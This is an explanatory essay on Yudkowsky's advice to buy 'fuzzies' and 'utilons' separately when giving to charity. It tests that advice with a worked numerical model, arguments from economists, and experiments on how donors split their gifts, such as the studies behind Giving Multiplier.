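# Yudkowsky's "Purchase Fuzzies and Utilons Separately" and Effective Giving

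## What the 2009 post advises

On 1 April 2009, Eliezer Yudkowsky posted a short essay, *Purchase Fuzzies and Utilons Separately*, on LessWrong, a new web forum about how to reason better. He wrote it for people who want to do good with their money and feel good about it. He advises them to get the feeling from small, personal good deeds and to choose large donations by calculation, regardless of how giving them feels. The essay became a standard text among rationalists, the community that formed around LessWrong, and in the overlapping effective altruism movement, which uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping that do the most good.

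Yudkowsky then worked for the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He posted at least one essay on LessWrong every day from 24 March to 1 April. In this one he says only that he works "in the nonprofit sector". A temporary rule barred discussion of AI on the site until May, so a reader who planned to send the institute part of some wedding donations could refer to it only as the establishment where Yudkowsky worked.

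### Fuzzies, utilons and multiplication

"Fuzzies" are the warm feelings a person gets from doing good. Yudkowsky treats them as something people can buy with money or time. A "utilon" is a hypothetical unit of good done, and it counts the same whether the person helped lives next door or on another continent.

The word "utilons" confused some readers. One commented that they only ever bought utilons, since they also valued their own happiness and that of their friends. Another said the confusion arose because utility in decision theory measures whatever a person prefers, while Yudkowsky seemed to mean the utilitarian sum of everyone's good. A day earlier, in *Money: The Unit of Caring*, he had used "utilons" in the wider sense, to measure anything worth doing. In the April essay, they stand for the good a donation does, excluding any benefit to the donor.

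Since nobody knows in advance exactly what a donation will do, the donor has to work with *expected* utilons. The expected value of a gift is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up. Suppose a project has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives and otherwise saves nobody. Its expected value is 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 0 = 100 lives, which is more than that of a clinic certain to save 50. "Shut up and multiply", the phrase that closes the essay, is Yudkowsky's slogan for doing this sum and acting on the answer, even if the clinic feels like the better cause. (One reader admitted to having puzzled over it as advice to multiply in the biblical sense.)

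Yudkowsky distrusts feelings here largely because of scope insensitivity, their tendency to grow little or not at all with the number of people helped. In his standard example, from *Scope Insensitivity* (2007), researchers asked three groups how much they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The groups answered $80, $78 and $88. Yudkowsky suggests that people may picture a single exhausted bird and base their answer on that image. Or they may pay just enough to feel that they have done their duty, an amount that depends on their personality and finances, not on the birds.

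These were answers to a survey, and a reader objected that budgets must account for part of the pattern, since someone who would give $100 to save 10 swans cannot give $1,000,000 to save 100,000. Budgets may well play a part, but they don't explain why the sums hardly changed when they were as low as $80. If the second explanation is right, half of the 2009 advice follows from it. People pay about the same for the feeling however many birds they save, so it makes sense to get that feeling from a small good deed.

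The economist James Andreoni had modelled this feeling two decades earlier, in *Giving with Impure Altruism* (1989) and *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods* (1990). In older models, a donor *i* cared only about private consumption *x*ᵢ and the charity's total receipts *G*, so utility was *u*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ, *G*). Such a donor is just as happy for others to pay, and, as Andreoni and Payne (2013) point out in *Charitable Giving*, the model absurdly predicts that only a tiny fraction of the population will give. Andreoni added the donor's own gift *g*ᵢ as a separate source of satisfaction, *u*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ, *G*, *g*ᵢ), and called that satisfaction "warm glow". The name is deliberately a little rude because the term doesn't specify the donor's motive, which could be sympathy, guilt or a wish for approval. Andreoni and Payne find that laboratory tests mostly support warm glow, though in an experiment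 by Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie it was weak, and concern for what the charity achieves explained most of the giving.

Fuzzies differ from Andreoni's warm glow in how they relate to the size of a gift, which matters for the advice. In Andreoni's model, the glow increases with the size of the gift, as EconPort's teaching handbook *Impure Altruism and Warm Glow* explains. Yudkowsky thinks fuzzies depend mostly on being close to the person helped, so a small gift can bring more of them than a very large one.

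### The lawyer and the open trunk

The essay begins with a lawyer who spends an hour volunteering at a soup kitchen. The lawyer could have worked that hour at the office instead and donated the pay, which would have hired someone to work at the soup kitchen for five hours. Yudkowsky discussed this old economics puzzle at length in *Money*, where his answer rests on comparative advantage: more gets done when people do the work at which they are relatively best and trade for everything else. People accept this when they feed themselves, and nobody raises cattle to avoid the pain of paying for beef. Yudkowsky thinks they forget it when the goal is a good cause, partly because it is painful to watch a bank balance fall, while people can't see how many hours of life they have left.

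Yudkowsky allowed some exceptions. People who cannot find more paid work may do best to give their time. A lawyer can also help a soup kitchen that needs legal work by donating a solid block of it, though this exception does not cover an hour scattered over three weeks between other jobs. Finally, a lawyer may need an hour of serving soup to stay motivated, which Yudkowsky thought was fine as long as the lawyer also donates the pay from some hours at the office.

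He copied this last allowance to the top of the next day's essay, and the rest of that essay develops it. His approach changed slightly between the two. In *Money* he still hoped to make writing a check feel more like a good deed, by asking donors to think of every hour they had worked to earn the money. A day later he was content for that feeling to come from somewhere else.

Yudkowsky describes a good deed of his own, equivalent to the soup kitchen. On a walk, he noticed a station wagon in a driveway with its trunk wide open. He saw no packages being carried into the house and nobody busy with the car, so he knocked and rang the bell. Someone had left the trunk open by accident. The deed took about sixty seconds, and he asks whether he can defend it as the best use of that time, given that he already works full time for a cause he considers important.

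Yudkowsky defends such a deed by saying that it restores his willpower much more efficiently than listening to music does. He also suspects that his altruism would fade if he made a habit of walking past problems. He has never tested this because the experiment does not seem worth the risk. His evidence is only his impression of himself, and he presents it as such.

Because these benefits go to Yudkowsky, he calls knocking on the door a "selfish good deed". A critic might distrust a selfish act that is meant to help others indirectly, because it has an ulterior motive. Yudkowsky replies that a critic who cares about ulterior motives should look past his selfish reason for knocking to the plain good deed underneath. He is surprised that he can call the deed selfish without feeling guilty, and that he still gets the sense of having done his good deed for the day as long as he knocks and somebody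 thanks him.

Some readers thought he had conceded too much. One pointed out that he could hardly have used those sixty seconds for anything else, since he was out on a walk. Another said that time is much less fungible than money, meaning that a spare minute is harder to move from one use to another than a dollar. These points seem right about the trunk, but they don't apply to donations, or to the lawyer, whose whole hour at the soup kitchen can displace an hour of paid work.

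### Three purchases for a billionaire

Yudkowsky then turns the habit into a rule for giving. Donors should buy fuzzies and utilons separately, because a person who tries to get both from one purchase gets little of either. He adds status as a third good that some donors want. As an example, he imagines advising someone who has just become a billionaire and is new to charity.

For fuzzies, Yudkowsky advises the billionaire to find a hard-working, poor woman who is about to drop out of a state college because her husband's hours were cut, and to give her a cashier's check for $10,000, personally but anonymously. The billionaire may repeat this as desired. For status, Yudkowsky advises donating $100,000 to the most fashionable X-Prize (a contest that offers a large sum for a technical feat such as private spaceflight), or to whichever other charity offers the most style for the least money,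 then going to the press events and bragging about the donation for five years.

Yudkowsky advises spending the remaining charity money on utilons, using "absolute cold-blooded calculation". The donor puts the outcomes of different charities on a common scale, states the uncertainties as percentages, and finds the charity with the most expected utilons per dollar. He says the donor must avoid scope insensitivity and ambiguity aversion, the preference for known odds over unknown ones even when the unknown ones are no worse on average.

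The donor gives to the top charity until its marginal efficiency, the good that one more dollar would do there, drops below that of the next charity on the list. The donor needs this stopping point because returns diminish as a charity works through its best opportunities. If charity A produces 10 utilons per dollar at first and charity B produces 6, the donor gives everything to A until further dollars there produce fewer than 6. A billionaire can reach that point with a single gift.

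Yudkowsky advises spending at least 20 times as much on utilons as on fuzzies. A donor who gives a student a $10,000 check should therefore give at least $200,000 to the most efficient charity. Fuzzies then come to at most 5% of the utilon spending, which he calls a reasonable overhead for staying altruistic. He does not derive the number 20, but judges that a multiple that large would leave no doubt that the spending on fuzzies was worthwhile.

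Three days later, the utilitarian writer Brian Tomasik posted *Yudkowsky on "Purchase Fuzzies and Utilons Separately"* on the forum Felicifia. He saw the scheme as a concession to human nature. People have tribal motivations and finite empathy, he wrote, so it may be too much to ask them to calculate the best use of every cent.

Yudkowsky counts the X-Prize gift as a personal expense, so it falls outside the proportion between spending on utilons and spending on fuzzies. Counting it as charity would look odd, because it makes up almost a third of the $310,000 that the smallest version of all three purchases costs. If the gift impresses the billionaire's friends more than a speedboat at the same price, the billionaire has no reason to buy the speedboat, but the money still counts as spending on status rather than altruism.

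Yudkowsky contrasts these three purchases with a single $10,000,000 check to a breast-cancer charity. He calls the check far more laudable than spending the money on parties, but expects it to bring less joy than being present when one person's life turns around, and to give the donor less to talk about than donating to an X-Prize. He supposes at least a thousand neglected charities could produce orders of magnitude more utilons with the same sum. He names none of them and does no calculation, so he illustrates the claim that buying separately is "far more efficient" without demonstrating it.

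### Ordinary donors, and two limits

Yudkowsky concedes that people who are not billionaires cannot buy so efficiently, since they cannot buy in bulk. He suggests they get their fuzzies from a fairly cheap charity with vivid beneficiaries, ideally ones they meet in person. They can volunteer at a soup kitchen, or just hold doors open for old ladies. He adds that nice clothes are probably a cheaper source of status than any donation. Under the 20-to-1 rule, someone who gives $2,000 a year to the most efficient charity they can find can spend up to $100 on gifts made for the feeling. Yudkowsky does not say how to count volunteer hours under this rule. He mainly asks that people let their serious giving justify this volunteering, without confusing the two.

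Yudkowsky puts two limits on the advice. The first is that a deed done for fuzzies must actually help someone, or at least do no harm, however well it keeps up the donor's morale.

The method may not work for everybody. Yudkowsky recommends it to people who find, as he did, that a good deed still lifts them after they admit it is selfish. Different things seem to restore willpower in different people, and he says nobody yet understands the deeper rules that predict who responds to what. A person who feels like a fraud when handing over the $10,000 check would get no fuzzies from it, and the essay contains no alternative for them.

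Both essays later appeared, lightly edited, in Yudkowsky's book *Rationality: From AI to Zombies* (2015). There, *Purchase Fuzzies and Utilons Separately* calls the lawyer "they" instead of "he", and the sentence about the power of professional specialization no longer ends with "it is how grownups really get things done". The matching passage of *Money* has the same cut, although Yudkowsky kept a blunter line a few paragraphs earlier, "This is what grownups do." The story of the trunk, the 20-to-1 rule and both limits are unchanged from 2009.

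## Why buying separately can do more good, and when it does not

The model below puts numbers on Yudkowsky's claim that buying separately is more efficient. It is new, not his, and the numbers are invented.

### A model with two goods

Suppose a donor has $1,000 and three ways to spend it. Each brings a fixed number of fuzzies and utilons per dollar.

| Option | Fuzzies per dollar | Utilons per dollar |
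|---|---|---|
| Personal deed | 10 | 1 |
| Optimized charity | 1 | 100 |
| Compromise charity | 4 | 30 |

A donor who gives all $1,000 to the compromise charity gets 4,000 fuzzies and 30,000 utilons. Suppose the donor instead spends about $333 on personal deeds and gives the other $667 to the optimized charity. The deeds produce about 3,333 fuzzies and the charity adds about 667, so the donor feels as good as before, but the utilons rise to about 67,000.

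This result depends on the numbers. If *f* is fuzzies per dollar and *u* is utilons per dollar, every split between the deeds and the optimized charity lies on the line *u* = 111 − 11*f*, which runs from (10, 1) to (1, 100). A split that produces 4 fuzzies per dollar therefore also produces 67 utilons. The compromise charity produces only 30, and it would have to produce more than 67 for the donor to do better by buying both goods together. Yudkowsky's advice thus relies on a guess that charities above the line are rare.

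One reader of *Purchase Fuzzies and Utilons Separately* said that Kiva, a website for making small loans to poor entrepreneurs, had given them both the most utilons for the money and the most fuzzies ever, because a repaid loan showed that the money had worked. Another reader found it suspicious that Kiva should be so good in several ways at once. Yudkowsky asked whether the first reader could have got even more fuzzies by giving less money to one person and following what happened to them.

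Gregory Lewis explains the suspicion in *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence*. He imagines Oliver, who argues that donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When Eleanor says she cares mainly about human welfare, Oliver says the opera is best for that too. What is best for one purpose is usually not best for another, so Oliver probably started from his love of opera. This is a good reason to check claims like the one about Kiva, but Kiva can justify a combined purchase without being the best at anything, as long as it lies above the line.

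In the example so far, every dollar spent on personal deeds brings the same number of fuzzies, which is unrealistic. Suppose instead that the first $50 brings all 4,000 fuzzies. The donor can then give $950 to the optimized charity, and the total rises to 95,050 utilons. The compromise charity would now need to produce more than 95 utilons per dollar to do more good than this split. The 19-to-1 split is also close to Yudkowsky's 20-to-1 rule.

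Diminishing returns also explain why a donor should buy both goods. If a fuzzy were always worth the same number of utilons to the donor, and returns never fell, the donor should put all $1,000 into a single option. A small fuzzies budget makes sense if the returns on fuzzies fall quickly, or if the donor needs a certain amount of them to keep giving.

The fuzzies budget is so small that it hardly matters how many utilons it buys, because nearly all the gain comes from moving the other $950. If the donor could get the same feeling from giving the $50 to the compromise charity, the total would rise only from 95,050 to 96,500 utilons.

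### Small donors and a single charity

At least for a small donor, the utilons from each extra dollar decline much more slowly than the fuzzies. Suppose a charity with $10 million produces 100 utilons with its next dollar, and that this figure falls in inverse proportion to its funds as they grow. After a gift of $1,000, the next dollar still produces 99.99 utilons. If the second-best charity produces 90 utilons per dollar, the donor has no reason to switch until the gift reaches about $1.1 million, a limit that matters to a billionaire but not to most people.

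In *Giving your all*, the economist Steven Landsburg (1997) concluded that people who care only about the recipients should make all their donations to one charity. He wrote that it makes sense to vary leisure activities because two hours of golf meet much of the need for exercise. But $100 to CARE, an aid agency, leaves world hunger almost unchanged, so if CARE was the best choice for the first $100, it is also the best choice for the second.

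Landsburg's proof uses first-year calculus. Three charities have funds *x*, *y* and *z*, and the donor adds Δ*x*, Δ*y* and Δ*z*, which sum to a fixed amount *C*. A donor who cares only about what the charities end up with wants to maximize *U*(*x* + Δ*x*, *y* + Δ*y*, *z* + Δ*z*). If the gifts are small compared with the funds, this is approximately

*U*(*x*, *y*, *z*) + *U*ₓΔ*x* + *U*ᵧΔ*y* + *U*_zΔ*z*,

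where *U*ₓ is the good that one more dollar does at the first charity, and likewise for the others. The donor maximizes the sum by giving all of *C* to the charity with the largest of these three values.

Many people split their donations because they are unsure which charity is best. Landsburg replies that the donor's best guess for the first check is still the best guess for the second. *The one charity theorem*, a short web essay with a similar proof, treats uncertainty in the same way, by including it in each charity's expected value. This assumes that the donor is neutral about risk. Someone who badly wants to be sure of making *some* difference does have a reason to split.

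The proof also fails if the good done jumps suddenly at some level of funding, or if the gift is large for the charity. For instance, two small projects might each need a known sum to reach a goal, and a donor could pay for both. Jumps matter less than they seem to, because donors can rarely predict them. A project on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter gets nothing unless its pledges reach a threshold. But since nobody knows what other people will pledge, each extra dollar raises the chance of success a little.

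The entry *Philanthropic diversification* on the EA Forum, effective altruists' main discussion site, likewise makes exceptions for very large gifts and very small charities. A commenter on the blog of the charity evaluator GiveWell thought that large funders have the best reason to diversify, since they cannot spend all their money well on the most important problem. Charities can also do more together than apart. LessWrong readers debated this possibility under *On Charities and Linear Utility* in 2011, and one replied that ordinary donors meet such cases too rarely to bother with them. Another LessWrong reader, who mostly followed Landsburg, still paid dues to a second organization because its political influence depended on how many members it had.

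Landsburg thinks that most people who split small donations do it for their own satisfaction. Suppose someone plans to give $100 to CARE today and $100 to the American Cancer Society tomorrow, and Landsburg mentions that he is giving $100 to CARE. He bets that the donor will still give to CARE. Yet his $100 helps CARE as much as the donor's would, so the donor must want something besides more money for CARE.

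The blog post *Scattershot and Worthy Causes* (2006) calls this choice between caring about others and wanting to feel good a false one. The choice does seem too narrow, because a donor might feel a duty to several causes and want to give to each regardless of what other people gave. But such a donor is no longer trying to do the most good per dollar. Yudkowsky is more accepting of split giving than Landsburg, since he would let someone who enjoys having ten charities to point to make ten small gifts from the fuzzies budget.

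### When a few options are far better than the rest

In the model, the compromise charity produces only 30 utilons per dollar. A skeptic could argue for 80, but the right figure depends partly on how far the best options stand out from the others. In *Fat Tails Discourage Compromise*, the pseudonymous writer niplav (2024) considers projects to help wild animals, scored on popularity and effectiveness. The projects worth considering form a frontier of those that no other project beats on both scores.

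If both scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), as people's heights roughly do, the frontier bulges outward and compromises do well. If both are lognormal, a few projects score many times higher than the typical one, and the frontier caves inward. In that case, niplav suggests a "barbell" strategy of choosing projects that are extreme on one score or the other.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose thousands of projects have independent, normally distributed scores on two scales, each with an average of zero. The outermost projects then lie roughly on a circle, so if the best specialists score 4 on one scale and 0 on the other, the best all-rounder scores about 2.8 on both (4 divided by √2). An even split between one specialist of each kind gives only 2 on each scale, so the all-rounder does better. But if the scores are the natural logarithms of what the projects achieve, each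 specialist achieves about 55 on its own scale and 1 on the other. The even split then does better, giving 28 on both scales compared with the all-rounder's 17.

Fuzzies may vary much less than utilons. If they hardly grow with the number of people helped, as Yudkowsky believes, no good deed will bring a thousand times as many fuzzies as another, though charities may well differ that much in utilons. When one score was normally distributed and the other lognormally, niplav found an almost straight frontier, where neither strategy clearly wins. In the calculation above, an all-rounder with a fuzzies score of 2 would produce about 32 utilons, slightly more than the 28 from an even split. Fat tails in utilons alone are therefore not enough to justify separate purchases. Yudkowsky's case depends at least as much on donors getting few additional fuzzies after spending a small amount of money.

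One reader of *Fat Tails Discourage Compromise*, who linked it to Yudkowsky's essay, added that other people may already have funded the projects that do well on both measures. If so, giving those projects another dollar may do little good.

Another reader objected that anyone who draws the two scores on one chart has already decided how to compare them, and could reach a different conclusion by changing the scale. Stretching an axis changes how the chart looks, but a project below the line between the specialists stays below it, because the line stretches too. The reader made a stronger point about cases where value does not rise steadily with the score. Beyond a certain point, for example, more popularity might only make the person running a project anxious.

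### Donors who enjoy effectiveness

Some donors feel good because their money achieves a lot. If the optimized charity brought such a donor 4 fuzzies per dollar instead of 1, they could give it all $1,000 and get 4,000 fuzzies and 100,000 utilons without buying the two separately. According to a 2008 post on Econlib, an economics website, such donors are the normal case. On this view, even people who donate only to feel better about themselves feel better because they believe they are improving the world, so they have a reason to look for charities that do improve it.

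But a donor can believe that a gift helps without feeling any better when it helps more. The survey about birds in oil ponds suggests that many people are like this. A LessWrong reader who did get fuzzies from saving hundreds of lives modelled them as the natural logarithm of the number saved. By that formula, saving 2,000 lives instead of 200 raises the fuzzies only from 5.3 to 7.6, while the good done rises tenfold. Such a donor may not need personal deeds to get fuzzies, but still can't use the feeling to tell a good charity from one that is ten times better.

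One commenter on GiveWell's blog argued in 2013 that people can *become* excited about effective altruism, since nobody's passions are fixed at birth. Another found helping someone in person far more satisfying than sending money to GiveWell's top charities.

In 2020, two effective altruists proposed deliberately combining fuzzies and utilons. They thought Yudkowsky's advice was valuable for individuals, but that the movement might do better if effective charities had more emotional appeal. They noted that the Against Malaria Foundation's website was spare and full of statistics, while the website of Make-A-Wish, which grants wishes to sick children, opened with one child's story. They suggested sending a moving video to a random half of a charity's donors and surveying both halves about their motivation.

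They called the idea speculative and warned that if emotional appeals raised a lot of money, a charity might put too much into marketing and gradually become less effective. Otherwise, the proposal fits the model well, because donors would get more fuzzies from the optimized charity without settling for fewer utilons.

### Money from different mental accounts

The giving budget is fixed in both the model, at $1,000, and Landsburg's proof, at *C*. The journalist Felix Salmon, in *On giving to charity*, called this the big flaw in Landsburg's argument, because nobody he knew gave that way. He also thought people would give much less if their giving were purely selfless.

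Yudkowsky had made a similar point a few days before the fuzzies essay, in *Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes*. He wrote that dollars are interchangeable in principle, but that people keep them in different mental accounts and need more willpower to part with some than with others. People also spread their donations to limit their regret if one cause fails. Telling them about another cause may therefore increase the total they give.

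Yudkowsky had heard the president of an organization complain that "This is the best thing you can do" had not worked well as a message. The X-Prize Foundation had done much better with rich donors by offering them something cool to do. Yudkowsky thought that calling a cause the best adds little motivation and invites discouraging comparisons with everything else a donor supports. He suggested keeping arguments about the highest return per dollar in a special forum, for people cold-blooded enough to ask.

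A reader later described this as Yudkowsky's own qualification of the fuzzies essay. It predates the essay, so it isn't a retraction, but it does limit what we can conclude from the model. Suppose a donor who would have given $1,000 to the compromise charity tries to separate the two goods, spends $333 on personal deeds, and then feels able to give only $250 to the optimized charity. The total falls from 30,000 utilons to about 25,300. Here, separation does more good only if the gift to the optimized charity is more than about $297.

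The effect of the gift therefore depends on where the money would otherwise go. If a donor gives $50 to a friend's fundraiser instead of spending it on a restaurant meal, the optimized charity loses nothing, but if the $50 comes out of the donor's charity budget, the optimized charity loses money that would have produced 5,000 utilons.

### Whether kindness is a purchase

Other readers doubted that people should think of kindness as something they buy. One compared holding a door open with buying a lottery ticket, which also brings a pleasant feeling. The reader said this feeling mostly fades once people understand that a ticket is worth less than it costs, but Yudkowsky still feels good about holding the door even though he knows he could do more good in other ways. If he may keep that feeling because it restores his willpower, the reader asked, why shouldn't a lottery player keep theirs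 for the same reason?

Someone answered that the appeal of a ticket comes from confusion, which people can correct, whereas they can't get rid of basic drives like the one to help. But someone who knows the odds can also enjoy a ticket and count the price as entertainment. *A Defense of Lotteries* (2010) points out that the benefit comes before the draw, while the buyer can imagine winning. A clearer difference is that telling people about an open trunk helps them, while a daydream about winning benefits only the player.

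The deed with the trunk also took almost nothing away from what Yudkowsky could donate, since he could not have turned a minute of his walk into a donation. This helps his case, because fuzzies that require no money leave the whole $1,000 for utilons.

Another reader held doors open to practice altruism, and found this approach, virtue ethics, more satisfying than maximizing utility. A self-described virtue ethicist replied that people use the term for several different claims. One is that habitual small kindnesses make people more generous elsewhere. That is a question for psychologists, some of whom suspect that a good deed makes people feel free to do less afterward. Yudkowsky partly shares the more hopeful view, since he fears that walking past problems would weaken his altruism.

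Virtue ethics can also mean that ethics is about being a good person and living a good life, rather than about the results of each act. The model has no category for this. Yudkowsky could reply that his advice is about a charity budget, and that people can be kind for any reason they like and still choose their main charity by calculation. The two views conflict when being kind takes money that would do more good elsewhere.

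Such a conflict came up in an EA Forum discussion of *Good judgment with numbers*. The dispute was over an article whose author thought effective altruists had taken optimization too far, and that it is sometimes right to give to local homeless people instead of the charities effective altruists recommend. A critic accepted that fuzzies and personal integrity could be reasons to help a homeless person, but still called the article's overall thesis unreasonable.

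The readers' confusion over the word "utilon" reflected a real disagreement about whether distance matters morally. One reader cared more about people close to him and thought it immoral to give everyone equal weight regardless of distance. Others disagreed. One said that fingers slammed in a door matter just as much a thousand light years away. Another suggested that distance changes a person's obligation to help, but not the suffering itself.

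Buying separately can do more good even when a donor cares considerably more about neighbors than about strangers. In the model, the donor would have to care 100 times as much about a neighbor as about a stranger before a dollar spent on the personal deed did as much good, by the donor's own standards, as a dollar given to the optimized charity.

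## What experiments on donors show

Yudkowsky's advice depends on what donors do when they can support a cause they love and an effective one separately. The Harvard psychologists Caviola and Greene (2023) tested this with money at stake in *Boosting the impact of charitable giving with donation bundling and micromatching*. They point out that training a guide dog costs about $50,000, while $100 can save someone in a poorer country from going blind from trachoma, an eye infection. Donors who hear about such differences mostly stay with the causes they care about. They will pick the better of two cancer charities, but few will switch from cancer research to malaria nets. Caviola and Greene suspected that many would pay for the nets if they could also keep supporting their favorite charity.

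### Splitting a gift with a favorite charity

In study 1a, 895 Americans each named the charity they cared about most. Participants in nearly all the groups then read about Deworm the World, a program against parasitic worms that experts consider about 100 times as effective as a typical charity. Participants could donate up to $100 and keep the rest, and the researchers carried out one randomly chosen person's decision. Some participants had to choose between the two charities. Others could also split the gift evenly, an option Caviola and Greene call a favorite-effective bundle.

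| Options | All to favorite | Even split | All to effective | Average gift to effective charity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either charity | 82.3% | – | 17.7% | $8.23 |
| Either charity, or a split | 45.6% | 51.6% | 2.7% | $14.51 |
| Favorite, or a split | 49.5% | 50.5% | – | $13.59 |

Adding the split to the two original options raised the average gift to Deworm the World by 76%, although people gave no more in total. The share of people who gave everything to the effective charity fell from 17.7% to 2.7%, but a much larger group moved away from giving only to their favorite, which produced the gain. A fundraiser whose audience already gives everything to effective charities could therefore raise less for those charities by suggesting a split.

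Another group could set the proportions themselves, and the median donor gave 75% to the favorite. That is three times as much as the effective charity received, whereas Yudkowsky's 20-to-1 rule would give most of the money to the effective charity. If Deworm the World really does 100 times as much good per dollar, a $100 gift split this way does about 26 times as much good as giving it all to the favorite, but only about a quarter of the good that Yudkowsky's ratio would.

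People who chose the even split gave an average of $51.81 in total, compared with $39.23 for those who gave only to their favorite charity. But people chose for themselves whether to split, so perhaps generous people are more likely to do so.

In a follow-up, the bundle worked about equally well whether the effective charity dealt with global poverty, animal welfare or global catastrophic risks. It did not increase effective giving among Indian participants, perhaps because 42.1% of them chose the effective charity even without it.

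People might also enjoy splitting their donations regardless of what the second charity achieves. To check this, Caviola and Greene offered 227 people three bundles, each pairing their favorite charity with a different second charity. They randomly picked one of the three second charities to describe as highly effective and another to describe as highly popular, and added nothing about the third. People chose the bundle with the "effective" charity 56% of the time, and each of the other two a little over 20% of the time.

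### How much the favorite charity needs

Caviola and Greene also tested whether gifts to a favorite charity have diminishing returns, as the case for a small fuzzies budget requires. In study 3, 242 people made four choices between giving everything to their favorite and splitting the gift in fixed proportions. When the favorite got 10% of the split gift, 31% of participants chose to split. That rose to 46% when the favorite got 40%, 59% when it got 60%, and 64% when it got 90%. Raising the favorite's share from 10% to 40% thus increased the proportion who split by 15 percentage points, while raising it from 60% to 90% increased it by only 5. Caviola and Greene take this as a sign of diminishing returns.

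With constant returns, a donor would always prefer one charity to the other, and so would accept all four splits or refuse all four. But many more people accepted when the favorite charity got a larger share, so they must have cared more about their first dollars to it than about later ones.

However, the returns do not seem to fall nearly as fast as Yudkowsky's ratio requires. The split closest to his 5% gave the favorite charity 10%, and 69% of participants preferred instead to give the effective charity nothing.

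In study 4, Caviola and Greene asked 265 people to rate the options. Those who chose the even split rated how well each option supported a personally meaningful cause. They scored the split 10.4 points below giving everything to their favorite charity and 20.5 points above giving everything to the effective one. For effectiveness, they rated the split exactly halfway between the two. Caviola and Greene conclude that giving half to a favorite charity feels almost as personal as giving it everything. This slightly overstates the result, since by these ratings the half gift kept about two thirds of the extra meaning.

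Donors who split their gifts may also look better to other people. When 394 people read about three imaginary donors, they judged the one who split the gift as warmer than the one who gave only to an effective charity, and more competent than the one who gave only to a favorite. Yudkowsky treats status as something to buy separately, but here a single split gift earned the donor a reputation for both warmth and competence.

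These experiments support Yudkowsky's idea that donors have separate motives and can satisfy them with separate donations. They test his advice only loosely, because giving to a favorite charity is a poor stand-in for a personal good deed in which the donor meets the person they help. Caviola and Greene also didn't offer a compromise charity that was fairly appealing and fairly effective, so participants never faced the choice that Yudkowsky thinks donors get wrong. Each participant made their decisions in one sitting, so the experiments can't show whether setting aside money for fuzzies keeps someone generous for years.

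### Giving Multiplier

Caviola and Greene then looked for a way to offer bundles to the public. In study 6, they added 5% to gifts that went entirely to the donor's favorite charity, 25% to gifts split evenly between the favorite and an effective charity, and 50% to gifts that went entirely to the effective one. This raised the average gift to the effective charity from $17.77 to $27.47, at a cost of $3.73 per participant. In study 7, 34% of participants were willing to give their own effective donation to a fund for matching other people's gifts, which was more than enough to cover the cost of matching.

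The researchers launched the website Giving Multiplier in November 2020. A donor picks any US charity and one recommended by experts, then moves a slider to divide the gift between them. By the end of 2021 the site had raised more than $1.5 million, over $1 million of it for the recommended charities. The median donor gave 60% of the gift to the recommended charity, a much larger share than in the experiment where people set their own split.

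The site had no control group, and its users differed from the people in the experiments. They had sought out a website about effective giving, and the matching rewarded them for moving the slider toward the effective charity. Caviola and Greene report in *Giving Multiplier after 14 months* that many had heard of the site on podcasts such as Sam Harris's *Waking Up*, and that Reddit and Twitter brought many visits but few donations. Still, 73% of donors said they had not heard of the effective charity they supported before, so the site did more than collect money from committed effective altruists.

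By June 2026, Giving Multiplier had handled 15,322 donations worth $6.07 million, of which $3.87 million (64%) went to effective charities. Annual donations fell from about $1.2 million in 2021 to $640,000 in 2023, then rose to $1.8 million in 2025. People evidently still like the offer, but we can't tell from these totals how much they would have given without it.

### Splitting without a favorite

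People also split their gifts when they have no attachment to either charity, as Baron and Szymanska found in 2011 with about 273 participants. Chan and Feldman repeated Baron and Szymanska's four studies with 1,403 Americans in *Factors impacting effective altruism* (2025), a registered replication whose methods and analysis they set out in advance.

In one scenario, charity A can save a life for $10,000 and charity B for $12,500, and both help the same groups of people. Participants gave B 18.6% of the money on average, although every dollar would have done more good at A. Across scenarios of this kind, the effect was *d* = 0.63, or 0.63 standard deviations. Psychologists usually call an effect of 0.2 small and one of 0.8 large.

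The effect was larger, *d* = 1.18, when the less efficient charity ran several projects. In one version, charity A puts $1 million into a project with a 75% chance of helping 10,000 children, and charity B divides the same sum among five projects, each with a 70% chance of helping 2,000. On average, A helps 7,500 children and B helps 7,000, about 7% fewer. But if B's projects succeed or fail independently, the chance that all five fail is only about 0.2%, so a donor to B is almost certain to help somebody. Yudkowsky would advise against giving to B, but the choice is understandable.

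Both effects may be overestimated. Chan and Feldman warn that any careless answer counted as splitting, because the efficient choice was to give B nothing. The donations were also hypothetical.

If Landsburg is right that people split small donations for their own satisfaction, they should recognize the efficient choice but feel better about a different one. Chan and Feldman asked participants which allocation was right, which would feel best, which was most efficient and which would do the most good. Participants gave B some money in 32% of answers to the questions about rightness and feeling, and in 28% of answers to the questions about efficiency and doing the most good. The gap is in the direction Landsburg would expect, but it is small. Most participants who gave B money seem to have misjudged what was efficient, or not thought about it, rather than knowingly given up utilons for fuzzies.

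Participants also favored people close to them, as Yudkowsky would expect, giving about 62% of the money to children in their own country when children elsewhere were equally needy. More surprisingly, they gave 65% to a charity that kept its donors anonymous rather than one that published their names. This may be weak evidence about how much people want status, since preferring anonymity in a survey requires no sacrifice and looks modest.

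### Whether good deeds restore willpower

When Yudkowsky wrote that a good deed restored his willpower, many psychologists thought willpower was a resource that people use up. According to this theory, called ego depletion, someone who has just resisted a temptation has less self-control left for the next task.

Large replications have since given the theory little support. Neuroskeptic, in *The End of Ego-Depletion Theory?*, described an international replication that found no significant effect. *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* found a small effect (*d* = 0.10) among 1,775 people. Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021), in *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, tested 3,531 people in 36 laboratories. Some crossed out the letter "e" in a text, following either easy or demanding rules, and then worked on unsolvable puzzles. Others wrote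 a story, with or without difficult restrictions, and then answered questions that required careful estimates. Doing the harder version of the first task made almost no difference to how people did on the second (*d* = 0.06, not significant).

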